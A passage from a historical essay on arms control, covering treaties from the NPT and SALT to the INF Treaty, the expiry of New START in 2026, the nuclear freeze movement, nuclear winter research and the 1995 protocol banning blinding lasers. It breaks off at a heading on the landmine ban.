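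The agreement seems to have had little to do with what the governments were doing. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall the month before, and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests three weeks earlier. The two sides also knew where they disagreed. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each state kept at every stage, as well as those it destroyed. Otherwise a state could destroy a hundred bombers in public while hiding two hundred more. Zorin answered that inspecting the remaining forces while states were still armed would amount to legalised espionage. They left out the sentence on this inspection so that they could publish the rest.

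Both men had a sensible point, and no wording could have satisfied both. The two governments put forward rival draft treaties in 1962, but neither led to an agreement. The phrase "general and complete disarmament" reappeared in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, as something the parties promised to negotiate about.

### The spread of the bomb

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Washington and Moscow both feared that many more countries would follow, and the Soviet government was especially worried about West Germany. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both thought such challenges could lead to war between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, fits this description better than any other agreement.

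The Non-Proliferation Treaty defined nuclear states as the five that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members had to forgo even "peaceful" nuclear explosives and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Under the agency's 1957 statute, inspectors had mostly checked projects that the agency aided, so this greatly expanded what they could inspect. Partly in exchange, the treaty renewed Eisenhower's promise by committing other parties to help states without the bomb with civilian nuclear technology.

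Not all of those states thought the terms were fair. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, refused to join a treaty that bound India but exempted China. Some states that did join worried about the inspections. West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections to steal industrial secrets. But they also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if the inspections let it confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

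A weakness of the system was that inspectors checked only the material that states declared. Iraq joined the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme, and inspectors uncovered the secret one only after the Gulf War of 1991.

### Missiles and defences against missiles

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' bombers, long-range missiles and missile defences, with extensive inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which would have been left with fewer weapons than the United States, refused. In 1972 the two countries signed two agreements, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site.

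The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences because a defence that could never stop a full attack might stop a weakened one. A country with such a defence might strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles, and hope to shoot down the rest. The enemy, seeing this, would build more missiles or be quicker to fire them. Leaving their cities exposed removed some of the reason to do either. Fear of the other side's build-up therefore drove the agreements.

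*The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that officials in the Nixon administration were also looking for an advantage, whereas supporters of disarmament were glad to stop a weapon of any kind. The Soviet Union was building missiles faster than the United States, and Congress was reluctant to pay for American defences. The agreements slowed the Soviet build-up but left the United States free to put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which it was ahead. Both sides then put more warheads on their missiles, adding thousands while keeping to the limits on launchers.

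Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that satellites allowed SALT to succeed where the freeze had failed. By the early 1970s American satellites could reliably count Soviet silos and submarines, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could see launchers but not the missiles inside them. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

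Two other things changed besides the cameras. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for space flights as for missiles, so even a clear photograph could be ambiguous. By about 1970 its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets were larger and visibly different. The Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. It is hard to say which change mattered most, but if the Soviet Union had still been behind, it would have had a good reason to refuse a freeze however well the satellites worked.

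### Giving up germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than any of these agreements, because it required states to destroy the weapons they already had. It opened for signature six weeks before SALT I was signed.

Biological weapons were frightening but awkward to use, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in November 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that it would use them if anyone attacked the country with germs. His scientific advisers argued that it was in America's interest to discourage everyone from developing germ weapons. American trials had shown that these weapons could kill over large areas, and they were cheap, so a poor country might gain a great deal from them, while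 a country that already had hydrogen bombs would gain little.

The convention has no inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors, and they would have had great difficulty anyway, because a laboratory that makes vaccines grows the same microbes as one that makes weapons, often with the same equipment, and a small stock can grow into a large one within weeks. The American government accepted the risk largely because it thought a state that cheated would gain little.

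The Soviet government disagreed. Though it was one of the convention's three depositary governments, soon after signing it began a large expansion of its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Genetic engineering had just become possible, and some leading Soviet scientists told the government that it could turn germs into much better weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

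States had readily agreed to give up germ weapons because the weapons did not seem very useful. That is a poor basis for banning a technology that is still improving, because states have more reason to cheat as the weapons become more useful. The convention may still have kept other states from starting programmes, but this is difficult to know without inspections.

Even the discovery of the Soviet programme did not lead to an inspection system. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, historians of the programme found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own research on defences against germ weapons.

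### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning underground nuclear tests as well. Instruments could detect the tremors from an underground explosion but could not always distinguish them from those of an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send teams to inspect suspicious sites. They had once asked for about twenty visits a year. Now they wanted seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Neither side moved further, and the treaty that summer did not cover underground tests.

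Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. Kennedy needed a number the Senate would accept. Khrushchev seems to have believed, after a conversation between American and Soviet diplomats, that three would be enough. Norman Cousins, the editor who had called for a world government in 1945, was now carrying messages between the two leaders. Khrushchev complained to Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into three and then looked foolish.

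Coe and Vaynman think that such failures have a common cause. A state can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival look, but the rival will see other things as well. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles, for example, also learn how to attack the base. Arms control is usually said to be scarce because states fear secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman consider an incomplete explanation because inspections could address that fear.

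They express this in a model, which takes a simple form if one leaves out a small discount for delay. Suppose that a secret effort to arm has a chance *q* of succeeding in any given period and costs *c*, and that success would gain the cheat *G*. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability *t*. The deal saves the two states an arms race or a war, and the most that the cheat can lose by wrecking it is this saving, *S*. The deal holds if

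(*q* + *t*(1 − *q*))*S* ≥ *qG* − *c*.

The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss it causes. Successful cheating is also exposed, because the new weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of *q* = 10%, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *c* = 1, the right side is 4, so the chance of exposure must be at least 40%, which requires *t* to be at least one in three. If spies and satellites can achieve that, the states need no inspections.

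If they cannot, inspections could raise *t*, but the inspecting state would also learn things that would help it in a war. Suppose it learned enough to make attacking worth 10 more to it than having no deal. It would then keep the peace only if it received the entire saving of 10, and the inspected state would gain nothing from the deal. There may or may not be a level of access that raises *t* enough without revealing too much.

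The documents they cite support this fairly well. A 1951 CIA study noted that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. In 1963 American analysts thought the Soviet Union mainly feared that visitors would find targets for a first strike, which was a reasonable fear for the side with fewer missiles. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no military secrets, so it cannot have objected to all inspections on principle. The United States, for its part, sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own soil, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and so make the United States look better.

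Cases from other periods follow the same pattern. Between the world wars the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were impossible to hide. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces, because those limits would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how weak British forces were. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein kept inspectors away from his palaces and security service, and the United States concluded that he was probably hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was hiding from the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown and had placed spies on earlier inspection teams.

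The test ban fits Coe and Vaynman's argument less neatly than some of their other cases. A Soviet government that could tolerate three visits a year to remote earthquake zones could probably have tolerated seven, and the Americans would not have learned much about Soviet missiles from four more visits. Fear of espionage explains why both numbers were small, but it does not explain very well why neither side would accept a number in between. Coe and Vaynman answer that American hawks were a problem only because the Soviet Union would not allow enough inspections to satisfy them. This is partly right, but Khrushchev's embarrassment and Kennedy's need for Senate votes look like separate obstacles.

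### Technologies embedded in civilian life

The test ban at least concerned an activity with few civilian uses. Many technologies are harder to limit, and in 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to work out which ones and why. They asked whether outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widespread, they will see a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

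| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites can check the limits | Warships and military aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on narrow inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear fuel: states accept close inspection | Biotechnology, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

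The nuclear entry explains how the NPT was possible despite the overlap between civilian and military plants, which had troubled the American consultants in 1946 and ought to make control nearly impossible. Nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so a government can let inspectors into one without showing them its tanks, its aircraft or much of its economy.

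Weapons in space became harder to limit over time. In 1967 states agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States was confident that it could detect violations on its own. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

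Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies in this way. Of the five in the worst corner of the table, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the unverified convention of 1972. The pattern is striking, although they did the sorting themselves and already knew the outcomes. The chemical industry is an awkward case for them because it is about as deeply embedded in civilian life as an industry can be, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections of chemical plants. They count chemical technology as having few uses because few military units handle chemical weapons, and they note that companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. This suggests that wide military use is a more serious obstacle than wide civilian use, which states can sometimes overcome by bargaining.

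They expect AI to end up in the worst category on both counts, and conclude that states will probably be unable to verify limits on having it. They suggest that states instead try to restrict the use of such technologies, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. They acknowledge that nobody could then respond to a violation until the damage had been done.

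## The nuclear freeze, nuclear winter and the abolition talks, 1979–1991

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which would have held them to equal numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. Six months later NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never voted on the treaty. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, raised military spending and appointed officials who talked about surviving a nuclear war, one of whom recommended digging a ditch and covering it with doors and dirt. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

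### The freeze

Randall Forsberg had worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that the 1963 test-ban talks had broken down over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and she wondered why the negotiators had not settled on five.

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980. It proposed that the two countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. They would also stop making uranium and plutonium for bombs. Each could maintain the weapons it had but not improve them,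 and reductions would come later.

Forsberg told Time for *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the proposal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". A town meeting could debate it in an evening. The simplicity was also meant to help diplomacy. The SALT negotiators had spent years working out how to count one side's weapons against different weapons on the other, and a freeze avoided this by stopping both sides where they were. A freeze would have been hopeless in 1946, but by 1980 the two arsenals were roughly equal. Forsberg also thought it was urgent, because both countries were about to deploy missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

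Reagan replied that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. Some supporters of SALT also had doubts. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, they thought a freeze would take years to negotiate, despite looking simple, and would do nothing about the dangerous weapons already in place. Satellites and seismic instruments could detect most missile tests and many nuclear tests, but an arms control specialist interviewed by The Texas Observer (1982) questioned whether anyone could verify a ban on making warheads. Many aircraft could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. If those proved too hard to check, Forsberg proposed leaving them out and relying on the limits on warheads, which would have made the freeze depend on the part that was hardest to verify.

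The public supported the freeze anyway. In November 1980, as Reagan won the presidency, voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts approved a freeze by 59% to 41%. By early 1982, 257 New England town meetings and six state legislatures had also approved one. In a national poll that April, 74% supported a freeze that both sides could verify. Support reached about 80% in some polls, although a similar share doubted that the Soviet Union would comply.

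On 12 June 1982, during a UN special session on disarmament, demonstrators marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. Two student reporters, Chapman and Kramer (1982), put the crowd at more than half a million in *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally*. According to the Arms Control Association, the police first estimated over 750,000. The usual figure is now a million. The march was probably the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. The UN session ended a few weeks later without agreeing on a disarmament programme.

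Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Reagan rejected it within weeks, but he also invited the Soviet Union to negotiate large reductions, and talks began in June. The House of Representatives voted down a freeze by 204 to 202 in August. In November, voters approved 25 of the 28 state and local freeze measures on the ballot. Soon afterwards, Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement.

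The House finally passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 to 149. By then opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed to have won. One amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and some members who supported it also voted for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside that October. The campaign then asked Congress to cut off money for testing new weapons for as long as the Soviets also stopped testing. The cutoff would have had the force of law, and proposing it lost the campaign some of its supporters in Congress. Forsberg's wording was simple enough for a town meeting, but politicians could also endorse it without giving anything up. The Democratic candidate Walter Mondale campaigned for a freeze in the 1984 presidential election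 and lost 49 of the 50 states.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a figure of more than 80 million. By either estimate, the film was one of the most widely seen warnings about a technology up to that time.

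The film does not make clear who started the war. The Defense Department had wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, and the filmmakers turned down its help rather than agree. They also removed a reference to the new American missiles in Europe. The filmmakers tried harder than the atomic scientists of the 1940s to direct fear at the weapons rather than the Soviets.

Freeze groups organised viewing parties for the broadcast and expected to win converts. Conservatives thought it would cause panic. In a discussion afterwards, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, complained of making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". Volunteers staffed telephone lines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

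Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They found no shift in views on arms or nuclear war, and no surge in messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups. Support for Reagan rose, the one change that surprised them. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had said on ABC straight after the film that it showed why the country needed its existing policy.

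In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found more change in a household survey that questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second round, people had nuclear war on their minds more. They thought they were less likely to survive one, were less eager to survive one, and had less faith that they could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

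The two studies are compatible, because one mainly measured opinions on policy and the other measured feelings and intentions. But many of the changes in the household survey also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it. The news could also explain it, because three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe as the first American missiles were arriving. The reported intentions may also not have led to action, since many people who say they intend to join a campaign never do.

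Reagan had seen the film in advance. In a diary entry that Mental Floss reprints, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. The film seems to have strengthened both his dread of nuclear war and his belief in deterrence, the policy its admirers wanted him to drop.

### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists announced a new reason to fear nuclear war. Sagan had studied dust storms on Mars, and some of his colleagues had modelled how volcanic dust cools the earth. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan used similar models to work out what smoke and dust from a nuclear war would do to the climate. They published the results in *Science* that December as *Nuclear winter*, a paper often called TTAPS after their initials.

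Explosions near the ground throw up fine dust, but fire is the worse problem. Burning cities, and especially burning oil and plastics, give off black soot that absorbs sunlight high in the air, so the upper air warms while the ground below gets dark and cold. Warm air above cold air is stable, which keeps rain clouds from forming and washing the soot out. The heating also changes the winds, which can carry soot into the Southern Hemisphere. Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that hundreds of earlier nuclear tests had not cooled the planet because governments had spread them over many years and mostly held them in deserts and on atolls, where there was little to burn.

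The five scientists ran several dozen scenarios. In their main one, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, equivalent to five billion tons of TNT, on military and industrial targets. In their model, wars of several thousand megatons could reduce average light to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures from a normal average of about 13°C to between −15°C and −25°C.

The most disturbing scenario used only 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenal, all of it on city centres. This could produce smoke with an average optical depth above 2 across the hemisphere. At an optical depth of 2, about 14% of direct overhead sunlight gets through. Land temperatures would stay below freezing for months.

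Sagan immediately argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small fraction of their size, so that no war could set off a nuclear winter. Others thought the finding changed deterrence. In 1984 The Harvard Crimson wrote that a country which struck first would commit suicide even if its victim never fired back. That prospect would deter leaders only if they believed the models, and a leader who did believe them might plan a smaller attack instead. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter supported its existing policy, including work on missile defence.

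The model was crude, as the five scientists partly acknowledged. It treated land and sea separately and could not represent weather or seasons. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) used a three-dimensional model in which the oceans kept the land warmer and rain removed some of the smoke. In this model, average summer temperatures in the northern middle latitudes fell by roughly 10 to 15°C, which Thompson and Schneider thought more like autumn than winter. A war in winter would cool the land much less. They considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely, although a summer that cold would still ruin harvests in many countries.

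By 1990 the original five, Turco, Toon and colleagues, had arrived at similar numbers. *Climate and Smoke* gave an average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20°C in the same latitudes, with up to 35°C in places. The five said their predictions had changed little because corrections had offset each other. For example, cities contained less timber than they had assumed, but fires produced more soot per ton of fuel. That account is a little generous to the 1983 paper, which had warned that the oceans would soften the cold but gave the more extreme temperatures in its summary.

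Some critics accused the scientists of putting a campaign ahead of the evidence. Sagan had described the theory in the Sunday magazine *Parade* weeks before the paper appeared, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) emphasized this timing. Sagan had also raised the possibility of human extinction. George Rathjens of MIT, whom Sagan had thanked for help with his *Foreign Affairs* article, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Seitz (1986) opened his attack, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, by quoting Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence.

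The criticism of the publicity is fair. About 100 scientists had reviewed the work at a private meeting in April 1983, more checking than most papers get, but few of them could have tested it with a better model by October. Sagan damaged his credibility again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough to do this, and the effects stayed local.

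But the basic theory has held up better than its critics expected. In 2007 the climatologist Alan Robock and two colleagues ran a modern climate model with 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. In the model, the world cooled by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years, and large farming regions cooled by more than 20°C. The cold lasted much longer than in the 1980s studies, because sunlight heated the soot and made it rise above the rain clouds. The −25°C in the original study was the temperature on the ground, not the size of the drop. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critical blog post, mistakenly contrasts it with Robock's single-digit cooling. The main uncertainty now is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would get there than Robock's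 group had assumed.

### Reagan's shield and the Reykjavik summit

Reagan made the decade's most hopeful proposal on 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, when he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would try to shoot down missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Reagan disliked relying on the threat to kill millions of Russians, and he hoped that everyone would give up their missiles once they were useless.

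The Soviet government saw the shield as a threat because a missile defence might encourage its owner to strike first. The same concern had led both countries to limit missile defences in 1972.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 in a plan he announced in January 1986. He and Reagan met at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to halve their long-range weapons and to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. On the last afternoon they discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles. Reagan then said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do that.

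Gorbachev's condition was that the United States keep its work on SDI inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. He wanted the shield as insurance against cheating, and pointed out that countries had kept their gas masks after banning gas. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, since the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union dairy equipment. They went home without an agreement.

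The missile shield that Reagan and Gorbachev were arguing about did not exist. The next year, a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to learn whether laser and beam weapons would work. The United States would therefore have given up little by confining the work to the laboratory for ten years. Gorbachev's fear was also premature, and his scientific advisers were telling him that the Soviet Union could overwhelm a shield cheaply.

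It is less clear that the summit came close to abolishing nuclear weapons. The two leaders had not worked out how to verify abolition or what to do about Britain, France and China. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified when she heard of the idea, and the American military had not studied it. But the proposed cuts in long-range weapons were more practical, and the argument over SDI delayed them for years.

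### Why the INF Treaty succeeded

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on SDI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, had publicly urged him to do so. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

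The treaty's inspections went much further than those of earlier agreements. Each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. American negotiators had also asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site. They dropped the demand once the Soviets signaled they might agree, because they did not want Soviet inspectors at secret American sites.

The United States had proposed these terms six years earlier. Perkovich describes how the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating these missiles altogether. One purpose was to show Congress that the administration was pursuing arms control, so that Congress would pay for new weapons. Few people expected the Soviets to accept.

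People who credit the military build-up say the Soviet Union agreed because NATO had deployed its missiles. The deployment gave NATO something to trade, but it does not explain the timing, because the Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks and did not return until 1985. The new American missiles could reach Soviet territory in minutes, which gave any Soviet leader a reason to want them gone, but Gorbachev's predecessors had refused the same offer.

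The case that public fear mattered is more indirect. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the film and the other events of autumn 1983 led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". That November, Soviet forces had gone on alert during a NATO exercise, and Reagan was shaken to learn that they might expect an American attack. He gave a much friendlier speech in January 1984. But he had written about abolishing nuclear weapons before the film, and he kept sending missiles to Europe after it. Overpeck finds no immediate effect of the film on Reagan's foreign policy. The freeze movement and the large protests in Europe probably did more, by making it harder for Western governments to refuse to negotiate. They may well be part of the reason for Perle's offer.

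Gorbachev seems to have been the most important cause. The offer had stood since 1981, but the Soviet leader had changed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and he did not think the United States was about to attack. Fear influenced him too. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 showed him how much harm even a little radioactive material could do, and he later said that the nuclear winter studies had affected him. His recollection of his own motives, made with hindsight, is modest evidence, but it suggests that Sagan's warning may have mattered more in Moscow than in Washington.

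In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. The Soviet Union broke up five months later.

### Hans Jonas, Günther Anders and the case for fear

Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979, just before these campaigns. It covers technology in general, including its effects on the environment. Jonas argued that modern technology has consequences so large and distant that nobody can predict them reliably. People therefore need a rule for deciding when forecasts conflict, and his was to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

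Jonas defended this partly by arguing that evolution proceeds in small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas technology advances in large, quick steps and may not allow a second chance. He also thought that technical developments gather momentum, so people are freest to stop them at the start. His main argument was that no one has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, even though a person may risk his own life and can hardly avoid risking some of what belongs to others. He held that the prospect of a brilliant future does not justify that gamble, because humanity can live without one.

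Jonas thought people had a duty to cultivate this kind of fear. People naturally fear what threatens them, but they have to make an effort to imagine harm to strangers not yet born. He also foresaw that a successful warning would look like a false alarm, and thought it would be very unjust to laugh at the alarmists afterwards.

Günther Anders, who had studied philosophy alongside Jonas in the 1920s, had made a more passionate plea. In a book of 1956 he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, such as a million deaths, which nobody can mourn as they would mourn one. He therefore thought his contemporaries were too calm about the bomb, and in his "Theses for the Atomic Age" he told them to have the courage to be afraid, and to "frighten thy neighbor as thyself". He wanted people to fear for the whole world, and so to take to the streets rather than hide in shelters.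 Schofield and Pavelchak's survey gives him some support, since people were both gloomier and readier to act after that November. But they had also come to feel helpless, which Anders had hoped to avoid.

Jonas's rule is hard to apply when there is a bad forecast for every choice. Forsberg feared that the next generation of missiles would lead to nuclear war. Reagan feared that a freeze would lead to it, by leaving the Soviet Union ahead and tempting it to attack. If one person thinks the chance of war is 2% with a freeze and 3% with a build-up, and another thinks the reverse, they can both give full weight to the worst outcome and still disagree. Only evidence about the probabilities could settle the matter, and Jonas proposed his rule because such evidence is usually missing.

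Jonas partly answered this by distinguishing between risking everything to gain something and risking everything to prevent a supreme evil, which he would allow in an emergency. He could also rank evils by whether people can recover from them, which makes extinction worse than tyranny because a nation can outlive a tyranny. Anders argued this way against the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had treated atomic war and totalitarian rule as comparable disasters. The ranking works if the choice is between certain tyranny and certain extinction, but it helps much less when someone is comparing a large chance of tyranny with a very small chance of extinction.

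Restraint can also have frightening results. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he considered whether an autocratic government might do better. By his own rule, he should have given great weight to what such a government might do with its power.

Jonas's argument is strongest against people who offer only a hope. It counts against Reagan's choice at Reykjavik to give up large cuts in existing weapons for a missile shield that might never work. But Reagan would have replied that he too was afraid, because someone might hide a few nuclear weapons after the rest were abolished. People can usually restate a hope as a fear of not getting what they hope for, so Jonas's rule needs an independent way to judge which fears are realistic.

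### The treaties in 2026

Most of the agreements of the Cold War and its aftermath are no longer in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The last agreement was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and extended in 2021. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

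New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the American government was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Russia's envoy in Geneva gave a compatible explanation, telling Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that Washington wanted to be free to use its spare capacity, which apparently means loading stored warheads back onto its missiles.

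Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But Kommersant reports that there are no unofficial understandings and no talks. Any such deal would have ended in August.

Russia has since pressed for negotiations. In late September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks would take a long time and should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 20 October he called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Russia also wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

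The American government wants China to join any new agreement. On 19 October President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, if the three met at a summit in China in November. Until someone negotiates a replacement, the main agreements still in force between Washington and Moscow, such as the hotline and a 1971 accord on nuclear accidents, are precautions against war by mistake and do not limit the number of weapons.

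## Humanitarian bans and the campaign against autonomous weapons, 1995–2026

Cold War agreements came mostly from fear that a war would destroy the countries that fought it. Governments have also banned weapons that threaten no country's survival, because of what the weapons do to people. The idea goes back at least to 1868, when a group of mostly European states gave up small exploding bullets. They reasoned that an ordinary bullet was enough to stop a soldier, so one that exploded inside him only added to his suffering. The laws of war also require armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

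The main forum for applying both principles to new weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. It covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few were developing lasers that could damage sensors or eyes. A strong laser pulse can burn the retina before the victim has time to blink, and doctors can rarely repair the damage. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the laws of war, then brought together doctors, lawyers and military officers to study the injuries.

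A US Army legal opinion of 1988 argued roughly that, since soldiers may lawfully kill each other, it is not obvious why they may not blind each other. The ICRC answered that blinded soldiers never recover, as many other wounded soldiers do, and that no army needs the blindness to be permanent, since a soldier who cannot see for ten minutes is already out of the fight.

In September 1995 the United States dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch had publicised several American laser projects, including one mounted on a rifle, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable blinding laser at arms fairs. American officials could see that other armies might soon aim such weapons at American soldiers, so fear that the weapons would spread probably helped the humanitarian case.

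CCW members adopted the protocol that October. It forbids states to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid making or keeping them, provides for no inspections, and does not cover blindness that results from lawful uses of lasers, such as attacks on optical equipment. All five recognised nuclear powers have joined, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale. The protocol is the clearest success among preventive prohibitions, but it required armies to give up little, since they kept their other lasers and their guns. Governments in 1995 knew fairly well what they were giving up, unlike those that banned bombing from balloons in 1899.

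### The landmine ban

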